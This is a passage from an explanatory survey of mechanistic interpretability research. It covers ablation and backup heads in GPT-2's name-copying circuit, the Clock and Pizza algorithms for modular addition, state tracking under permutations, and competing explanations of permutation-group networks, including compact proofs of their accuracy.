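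The word "backup" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text with the model intact. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that such heads do not switch on at all. They changed the name movers' signal in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite name. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers changed roughly in proportion to the signal, always in the direction that opposed the change, whereas a true backup would have done nothing until the signal was weak enough. Head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as any other.

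On this account, ablation releases an opposition that was already present. Ten heads in one small model are limited evidence for a general rule, but the result fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups contribute 0.57 before anything is removed. Both accounts imply that ablation underestimates the name movers.

### Circuits that omit the model's mistakes

Measuring a circuit's faithfulness also means removing parts, in this case everything outside the circuit. The average margin can stay high even if those parts decide the answer for a few of the test sentences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore checked separately whether circuits reproduce a model's right and wrong answers.

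GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested the original circuit and three found by automated methods, replacing the activations of all components outside each circuit with averages. The circuits matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its correct answers, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The original circuit reproduced 15.2 per cent of the errors and, with only two names to choose from, gave the right answer in the other 84.8 per cent of the sentences the model got wrong.

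The researchers then searched for omitted attention heads that would bring the errors back. They added 63 head outputs, each at a particular position in the sentence, and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences. The model got 225 of these sentences wrong.

| Circuit | Model errors reproduced |
|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% |
| Original, with all scores shifted towards the wrong name | 20.4% |
| Original plus a similar set of random heads | 17.3–41.3% |
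| Original plus the selected heads | 75.1% |

Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. The comparisons with random heads and shifted scores show that the improvement did not come just from the circuit being larger or making more mistakes.

Many of the 137 newly reproduced errors depended on which object was being given. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences. In another test, they kept the original circuit but replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers (the heads that write names) with the one from the larger circuit. This change alone produced the wrong name in 120 sentences. The name movers still copied a name, but the altered signal made them copy "John".

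A model's wrong answer often beats the right one only narrowly, so any disturbance could reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing errors with correct answers that had similar margins, and the gap on this task remained. The size of the gap depends on how researchers replace the removed activations. Not every circuit has this problem. In a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit found automatically reproduced 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers.

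### Neuron groups with several working subsets

Ablation can also make a group of components look more special than it is. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs and whether other neurons could also cause it. Using three smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons, he tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

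One question was who killed the father of the film's main character. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing four of the 12 was enough to make the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". Across all the questions, the smallest sufficient subset had between one and eight neurons. Random groups of 12 never changed the answer.

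Two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change the answer. Among questions where the whole group could change the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

These alternatives are not backups, because changing either subset disrupts the answer, whereas a backup preserves it. They can arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. If "Scar" leads by 3 points and changing any one of four neurons reduces the lead by 2, changing any two is enough to overturn the answer, so the four contain separate pairs that both work. If "Scar" leads by 7, all four are needed. Yavuz's results are consistent with this. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate alternatives existed for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. However, he chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results,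 and he selected neurons mainly for their individual effects, which would miss a perfect backup.

In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by which a model scored the right capital city above other answers by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made no difference. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model relied on these neurons even though they held no detectable information about the particular city.

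### What defenders of the original circuit can still claim

Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires telling important components from unimportant ones, and that partial repair rarely hides the most important ones. This defence of removal experiments is weaker for the name task, where repair was almost complete. The better evidence for the name movers comes from path patching and from tests of what they copy, neither of which depends on the model failing without them.

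The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

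Zhang and colleagues' results also support the circuit's main route, because most of the recovered errors passed through its S-inhibition heads and name movers. The added heads changed the information on that route without replacing the route itself.

The circuit is not complete, and Wang and colleagues never said that it was. It fails their hardest completeness test and includes only attention heads, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. High accuracy also does not show that a circuit is the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that both complete the sentences perfectly but share only 4.1 per cent of their combined parts. That result describes what each subnetwork can do with the rest of the model removed, which may differ from what it does in the intact model.

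The three-step procedure of listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and answering with the other also doesn't fully describe how GPT-2 small behaves. The procedure ignores the object being given and is always right on these sentences, while GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name because of that object.

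## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Few studies check whether an explanation of one network also holds for others trained on the same task. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium or in a network trained from another seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit found in a model trained on disease data as a definitive account of the disease unless the circuit appears in several training runs.

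Modular addition is a good test case because researchers can train hundreds of small networks to do it. Nanda and colleagues had found that a one-layer transformer adds by rotating around circles, a method now called the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had constant attention, which always gives both input numbers the same weight. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles but seemed to add them in different ways.

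### Adding by averaging

The Clock has to multiply the cosine of one number's angle by the cosine of the other's. Normal attention can help, because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight that depends on the input. Constant attention can only add the two vectors. The network with constant attention used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, which has three steps for each frequency.

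1. Place *a* and *b* on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the point halfway between them.
3. Work out which line through the centre this midpoint lies on, and give the highest score to the answer that belongs to that line.

On an ordinary clock face, for example, the following pairs all add up to 6 modulo 12.

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 o'clock | 1.00 |
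| 2 and 4 | 3 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 8 and 10 | 9 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 12 and 6 | none | 0.00 |

The midpoints all lie on the line from 3 o'clock to 9 o'clock. Every other answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. In general,

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)]

The midpoint's direction therefore gives half the angle of the sum, or the exact opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The network has to double the angle and treat opposite directions as the same. Absolute values do both, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is within 0.17 of cos 2*t* for every angle *t*, and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for a candidate answer *c* is then approximately

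|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a strength that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are on the circle and is zero when they are opposite. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but all have their midpoint at the centre of the clock face, so the network can't distinguish the pairs. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are so nearly opposite that a little noise could change the answer.

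Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had *k* = 17, 3 and 44. If the three circles had equal weight, the right answer's score would be the sum of their three strengths.

| Difference between *a* and *b* | *k* = 17 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
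| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Each of the last three differences makes one circle almost useless, but the other circles still favour the right answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network's input table, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, and with six it got all of them right. The three extra circles work best for the pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this kind of correction as a majority vote, in which each neuron's contribution is biased but the biases cancel out across many frequencies and phases.

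### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Both networks always answered correctly and both had circles, so Zhong and colleagues needed measurements on which the two methods should differ. One was gradient symmetry, which compares how small changes to each number's vector would affect the scores. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the same change to either vector should have the same effect, while in the Clock the effects generally differ.

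The other measurement, distance irrelevance, compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers with the same difference to how much it varies among all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, where the difference largely determines the score.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

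The researchers also compared the two formulas on the network with constant attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. Anyone who had tested only the Clock formula could have concluded that it was roughly right and the network was noisy.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that mixed constant and normal attention in different proportions. Networks with little normal attention learned the Pizza and those with more learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher proportion of normal attention. The researchers suggest that extra width improves the other layers more than it improves attention.

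Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. But the two algorithms together described only a minority of the networks, because just 34 per cent of those with one layer, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met the researchers' standard for having circles.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a calculation with a large modulus into separate calculations with smaller ones. The smaller moduli must multiply to give the large one, and no two of them can share a factor greater than 1.

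For example, 6 is 2 × 3. To add 5 and 4 modulo 6, one can use only their remainders.

- **Modulo 2:** 5 is odd and 4 is even, so the sum is odd. The answer must be 1, 3 or 5.
- **Modulo 3:** 5 leaves 2 and 4 leaves 1, which add up to 3, so the remainder is 0. The answer must be 0 or 3.

Only 3 is in both sets. Mathematicians call such sets of evenly spaced numbers cosets.

This cannot work for 59, because it is prime and has no smaller factors to use. The approximate version replaces exact cosets with sets of numbers that produce similar, but not equal, responses in a neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to a wave with a frequency of 11. Modulo 66, the wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 12, 24 and 36. Modulo 67, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, and its values at 0, 12, 24 and 36 are 1.00, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.85.

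A set of this kind favours some answers without strictly ruling out the rest. The network adds up the contributions from several frequencies, and the right answer gets the highest total because it scores well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

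The researchers first hypothesized that networks would learn the exact theorem when the modulus had suitable factors. Early results supported this, because the networks preferred frequencies that divided the modulus. But a network often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not correspond to exact cosets. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency, which led them to the approximate version of the theorem.

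The main evidence is that first-layer neurons look much the same in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. Most of them respond to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, some neurons in later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

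The abstract algorithm is broad enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza when their neurons follow waves, because any such neuron responds to an approximate coset by the paper's definition. It predicts how many frequencies a network needs, but not the weak scores that a Pizza network gives to pairs that are far apart on its circles.

### Did the Clock networks use the Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the two kinds of transformer use the same method even at the level of detail that Zhong and colleagues had studied. They downloaded one of that team's Clock networks and looked at the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency. The inputs filled a disc, as the midpoints in a Pizza do, whereas in a Clock they should lie around the edge of a circle.

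They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With both normal and constant attention, most neurons responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together on the neuron's circle. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their results still show differences between the two kinds of transformer, mostly small but statistically significant. Gradient symmetry separated the two kinds more clearly, although some individual networks overlapped. A few neurons in the networks with normal attention also responded directly to *a* + *b*, as the Clock requires, so normal attention may add a little of the Clock to a method that is mostly Pizza.

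The fourth design received the two numbers as separate inputs, without attention, and its neurons kept the two angles separate. It responded about equally to all pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same general solution, because its four-dimensional representation can be flattened into the Pizza's disc.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Language models can also learn different methods for the same task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements.

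A transformer has too few layers for the obvious method of updating the objects' order after every rearrangement, as with a full game of Othello. But it can combine neighbouring rearrangements without knowing the order of the objects. One layer combines them in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2⁷ is 128. Li and colleagues call this method the associative algorithm.

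Other models learned the parity-associative algorithm, which adds a shortcut to pairwise combination. Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps. A model only needs to count the odd rearrangements to find out whether the whole sequence is even or odd. This rules out half of the possible final orders, leaving three of six for three objects or 60 of 120 for five. The model then uses pairwise combination to choose among the remaining orders.

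The researchers worked out in advance what probes and activation patching should show if a model used the associative algorithm, the parity version, step-by-step updating or a fully parallel calculation. They found no sign of the last two. Some models matched the predictions for the associative algorithm and the rest matched those for the parity version, and the probes and patching always agreed on which. In models that used the parity version, probes could read parity from early layers, where some attention heads attended mainly to odd rearrangements. Models that used the associative algorithm had no such heads, and probes could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

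Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training data could change it. Architecture and starting weights had more influence than model size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity version if they had not.

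Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models that were first trained to predict parity then used the shortcut, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have used the associative algorithm. Untrained models that were first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm, while training first on documents made of random symbols made no difference.

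These results rule out some methods more firmly than they establish the two that remain. Li and colleagues say the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient evidence, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

### When do two mechanisms count as one algorithm?

Computer scientists asked when two algorithms count as the same long before anyone applied the question to neural networks. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) illustrates the problem with Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 21 and 6, one version divides 21 by 6, leaving a remainder of 3, then divides 6 by 3, leaving no remainder, so the answer is 3. Another version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, reducing 21 to 15, 9 and then 3, and then 6 to 3, until both numbers are 3.

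People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. If a simple machine divides by repeated subtraction, the difference disappears. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". They also describe very different algorithms connected by a series of changes so small that it is hard to say where the difference arises. Zhong and colleagues' mixtures of constant and normal attention form a similar series, with possible hybrids near the boundary.

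*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the choice of when two programs count as the same algorithm "a subjective decision" between two extremes. One treats every program as its own algorithm, and the other treats all programs that give the same outputs as one. Neither extreme is useful for interpretability. Under the first, every seed would give a different algorithm, and under the second, all networks that add correctly would share one, so there would be nothing to discover. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) takes the more practical position that several definitions may each capture the idea to some degree.

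Researchers proposed several definitions of sameness for neural networks in 2026. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests that two networks trained from different random seeds have learned the same features if rotating one network's activation space lines its features up with the other's. Under this definition, networks could match in their activations even if their individual weights look different.

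Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, separate an algorithm from the circuit that carries it out. By their definition, two networks have the same algorithm for modular addition if both add angles using Fourier features. The researchers changed how training distributed its corrections among neurons, which increased the effective number of neurons in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256 without changing the algorithm in this sense. The networks that used more neurons coped better when the researchers deleted some, but those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast.

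Sun and Toneva propose a test that does not require knowing the algorithm. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if the comparison does no better than chance.

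They tried this on the networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number exactly once. The four sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two counting methods. The intermediate score among the sorting methods is reasonable, because they all sort but in different ways, so whether they count as the same depends on the level of description. On completing a sentence with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Anyone using the test must still choose a level, and Sun and Toneva argue that a definition without one would fail. The test also compares activations only through linear maps, so it could miss nonlinear similarities.

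The argument over the Clock and the Pizza is therefore partly about facts and partly about the level of description. Experiments can show whether the neurons' inputs lie around a circle or fill a disc, but whether a disc and its four-dimensional counterpart are one algorithm depends on what the description is for. Researchers can make the level of a hypothesis clear by stating which results would count against it.

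| Hypothesis about a network that adds modulo 59 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| It combines several periodic signals | Important neurons that do not follow waves |
| It averages two points on each circle | Scores that do not depend on *a* − *b* |
| Its main circles have *k* = 17, 3 and 44 | Other circles that matter more |

A network trained from another seed could easily contradict the last hypothesis without affecting the first. Researchers also need to state the range of inputs a hypothesis covers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of one task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that even a single network may use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task.

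Li and colleagues found two kinds of model for the shuffling task, and the hypothesis that the model combines neighbouring rearrangements is true of both. Only the more detailed hypothesis, with parity as a separate variable, explains why some models still get the parity right when a sequence is too long for them to get the order right.

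## Why did three studies of the same small network reach different explanations?

A network with one hidden layer can learn to combine two permutations (rearrangements) perfectly, and three teams have reverse-engineered networks that do this. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that its neurons check which sets of permutations the inputs belong to. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both earlier teams had missed.

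In the main version of the task, the network receives two permutations of five objects, *x* and *y*, and must name the permutation that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations and so 14,400 pairs. The network receives each permutation as an arbitrary symbol. In effect, each neuron has a left weight for every possible *x*, a right weight for every possible *y* and an output weight for every possible answer *z*. The network adds up the neurons' contributions:

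score(*z*) = sum of output weight(*z*) × ReLU(left weight(*x*) + right weight(*y*))

It also adds a constant for each answer. So an explanation has to account for three lists of 120 numbers per neuron, and for how the neurons work together.

### Groups, cosets and representations

Three objects have only six permutations. The permutation written 312 moves the objects in places 1, 2 and 3 to places 3, 1 and 2. The product *xy* means doing *y* and then *x*. If *y* is 213 and *x* is 132, the object in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3, and *xy* is 312. Doing *x* first gives 231, so the order matters.

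These permutations form a group. Combining any two gives another member, one member (123) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. When several are combined in order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. Addition modulo a fixed number gives the simplest kind of group.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the permutations 123 and 213, which leave the object in place 3 where it is, form a subgroup. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup depend on whether the multiplication is on the left or the right.

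| Cosets | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cosets: where the object in place 3 goes | 231, 321 | 132, 312 | 123, 213 |
| Right cosets: where the object that ends in place 3 came from | 312, 321 | 132, 231 | 123, 213 |

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their product. The six permutations of three objects match the six ways of placing an equilateral triangle back on itself, each of which can be written as a 2 by 2 matrix. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations.

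The permutations of five objects have a similar "standard" representation. Its 4 by 4 matrices permute five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, as the triangle's matrices permute its three corners.

### The matrix hypothesis

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network computes the answer in three steps, where ρ(*x*) is the matrix for *x*.

1. Turn the inputs into the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*).
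2. Multiply them to get ρ(*xy*).
3. Multiply this by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate *z*, and use the trace of the result, the sum of its diagonal entries, as the score.

If *z* is the correct answer, the matrices in the third step cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the triangle's matrices, the correct answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1.

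This was a natural guess because it extended a well-tested result. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *z*)), which is twice the score Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence from their main network.

1. **Scores.** Traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Using only this part of the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent.
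2. **Input and output weights.** The input vectors could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, exactly those belonging to the two representations. The same directions accounted for 94 per cent of the output weights.
3. **Neurons.** Of the 128 neurons, 7 dealt with the sign and 119 with the standard representation, and 2 never fired. A linear map could recover the matrix ρ(*xy*) from their activations almost perfectly.
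4. **Ablations.** Removing the directions for the standard ρ(*xy*) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing those for ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*) from the neurons' activations made no difference.

The researchers found the same pattern in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups. But they had not shown how neurons multiply 4 by 4 matrices. Multiplying matrices requires multiplying their entries, while a neuron adds its inputs and sets negative totals to zero. They worked out the calculation explicitly only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign. The product also accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' activations, compared with 76.7 per cent for the two input matrices.

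The permutations of five objects have a second representation with 4 by 4 matrices, made by multiplying each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation. Over 50 seeds, the networks learned it much less often than the standard one, which was also puzzling because it looked no more complicated.

### The coset hypothesis

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They also noticed that the weights concentrated on particular representations, but then looked at the raw inputs to individual neurons. In one neuron, the left weights took only a few distinct values, and permutations with the same value formed cosets of a 20-member subgroup.

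The researchers then tried all 156 subgroups of the five-object group on every neuron. For the vast majority of neurons, they found a subgroup for which less than a millionth of the total variation in the weights remained within its cosets. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

A small example shows how cosets can help with multiplication. Suppose a neuron checks whether *xy* moves the object in place 3 to place 1. This happens only if *y* moves the object to a place whose contents *x* then moves to place 1. Places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. The left weight is the value of the place that *x* moves to place 1, and the right weight is minus the value of the place to which *y* moves the object. The neuron's input is the sum of the two weights.

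| | *y* moves 3 to 1 | *y* moves 3 to 2 | *y* moves 3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* moves 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *x* moves 2 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* moves 3 to 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The weights cancel exactly when the intermediate places match. The neuron fires in the three cases above the diagonal, and another neuron with all signs reversed can fire in the three below it. If either fires, *xy* does not move the object in place 3 to place 1, so the network can lower the score of every answer that makes this move. With five objects, there are 25 such pairs of starting and final places, and together they identify the answer.

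Most of the earlier evidence also fits this explanation. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The score in the matrix hypothesis is therefore the number of objects that *z* moves to the right place, minus 1. A network that only counts those objects would give the same scores without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces, and showed that weights constant on cosets concentrate on a few representations, a concentration Chughtai and colleagues had already observed.

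They could reproduce the evidence that the network stores and multiplies matrices only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also reported results that the matrix hypothesis did not predict. Neurons that responded to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. For neurons that shared only the general type of subgroup, the correlation was about zero.

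Replacing the trained network's ReLU function with the absolute value, which makes negative inputs positive, reduced the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, although one would normally expect changing a trained network's activation function to damage it. This makes sense if each neuron's role is to distinguish zero from everything else, because one neuron using the absolute value can do this as well as two ReLU neurons.

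### What both explanations had missed

Chughtai and colleagues had shown which space the weights occupied, but the 4 by 4 matrices alone allow 16 dimensions of possible weights, so Wu and colleagues examined which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had found that in networks that add, the angle in a neuron's output weights is twice the angle in its input weights. This led Wu and colleagues to guess, correctly, that the permutation networks would have a matrix version of the same relation.

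For three objects, the result is easiest to picture with arrows from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Each of the six matrices moves every arrow onto one of the three arrows. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these arrows, *u* and *v*, which can be the same. All the neurons also share one further arrow, *p*, which can point in any direction. The scores are then

score(*z*) = − sum over all pairs of (*u* · ρ(*z*)*v*) × ReLU(*u* · ρ(*x*)*p* − *p* · ρ(*y*)*v*)

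where the dot measures how closely two arrows align. For five objects, there are five arrows in four dimensions and 25 pairs.

Both earlier observations follow from this formula. All the weights come from entries of ρ, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The left weight depends only on which corner *x* moves to *u*, so it is constant on a coset, as Stander and colleagues found. The values 1, 0 and −1 in the last table are the positions of the three corners along *p*. The new findings are that the neurons share the same *p*, cover every pair of arrows and use the same arrows in their output weights.

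With these values, calculating 132 × 213 activates three of the nine neurons. The neurons for moving 1 to 1 and 3 to 3 each have activation 1, and the neuron for moving 3 to 1 has activation 2. Each neuron subtracts its activation from the score of every candidate that makes the corresponding move and adds half its activation to every other score.

| Candidate | Moves it shares with active neurons | Score |
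|---|---|---|
| 123 | 1 to 1 and 3 to 3 | −1 |
| 132 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 213 | 3 to 3 | 0.5 |
| 231 | 3 to 1 | −1 |
| **312** | none | **2** |
| 321 | 3 to 1 | −1 |

The right answer gets the highest score because none of the active neurons lowers its score. Other inputs activate different neurons, but the right answer always scores 2 and the other answers get the same five scores in some order. The network never has to calculate ρ(*xy*) as a separate step.

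The formula may also explain why networks learned one set of 4 by 4 matrices more often than the other. The standard representation needs five arrows, so a complete set of pairs takes 25 neurons. Its counterpart with the sign needs at least ten arrows, and so at least 100 neurons. Across all the representations of this group, networks more often learned those that need fewer arrows.

### Interventions that did not separate the explanations

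Stander and colleagues had warned that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data". They became confident in the coset hypothesis only after intervening on the networks, and they counted the absolute-value result as evidence against the matrix hypothesis.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers under addition modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so it has no useful cosets. Both columns give average accuracy over 128 networks.

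| Change to the network | Five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

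Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both types of network. Using the absolute value also reduced the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045 in the networks that add. The interventions could have provided evidence against the coset hypothesis, but their success only weakly supported it.

The formula explains the absolute-value result in another way. ReLU(*t*) equals half of *t* plus half of its absolute value. When the network adds up all the pairs, the *t* terms cancel, so using the absolute value instead of ReLU doubles the scores. In a network that is already almost certain, this roughly squares the loss. Squaring 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 4 × 10⁻¹², which accounts for most of the drop that Stander and colleagues saw.

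The comparison rules out exact cosets, but not the approximate cosets that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes for networks that add. If networks that add use approximate cosets, the interventions may have worked on both kinds of network for related reasons.

### Explanations that guarantee accuracy

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that a vague or incomplete explanation would fail. They used compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method turns an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. If the explanation captures how the network works, the program should do this faster than checking every input would.

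Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how 151 small transformers work to prove their accuracy with less computation. The transformers find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the researchers had found that they do this by attending most to the largest number and copying it. Checking all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95.3 per cent accuracy. A proof that took about 2²¹ operations guaranteed only 70 per cent.

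The guarantee falls because the program must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained errors in different parts of the network may cancel in practice, but unless the explanation shows how they combine, the program must treat them as all adding up.

For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues' program has four steps.

1. Build an idealized network that follows the formula exactly.
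2. Calculate its margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one. Since the idealized network has the same margin for every pair of inputs, checking one pair is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

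A false explanation cannot produce a guarantee above the network's true accuracy. It lowers the guarantee, because the idealized network matches the real one less well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, because a good explanation should give a high guarantee with a short calculation.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and compared three ways of guaranteeing their accuracy.

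| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset hypothesis | 0% | – |
| New formula, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New formula, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |

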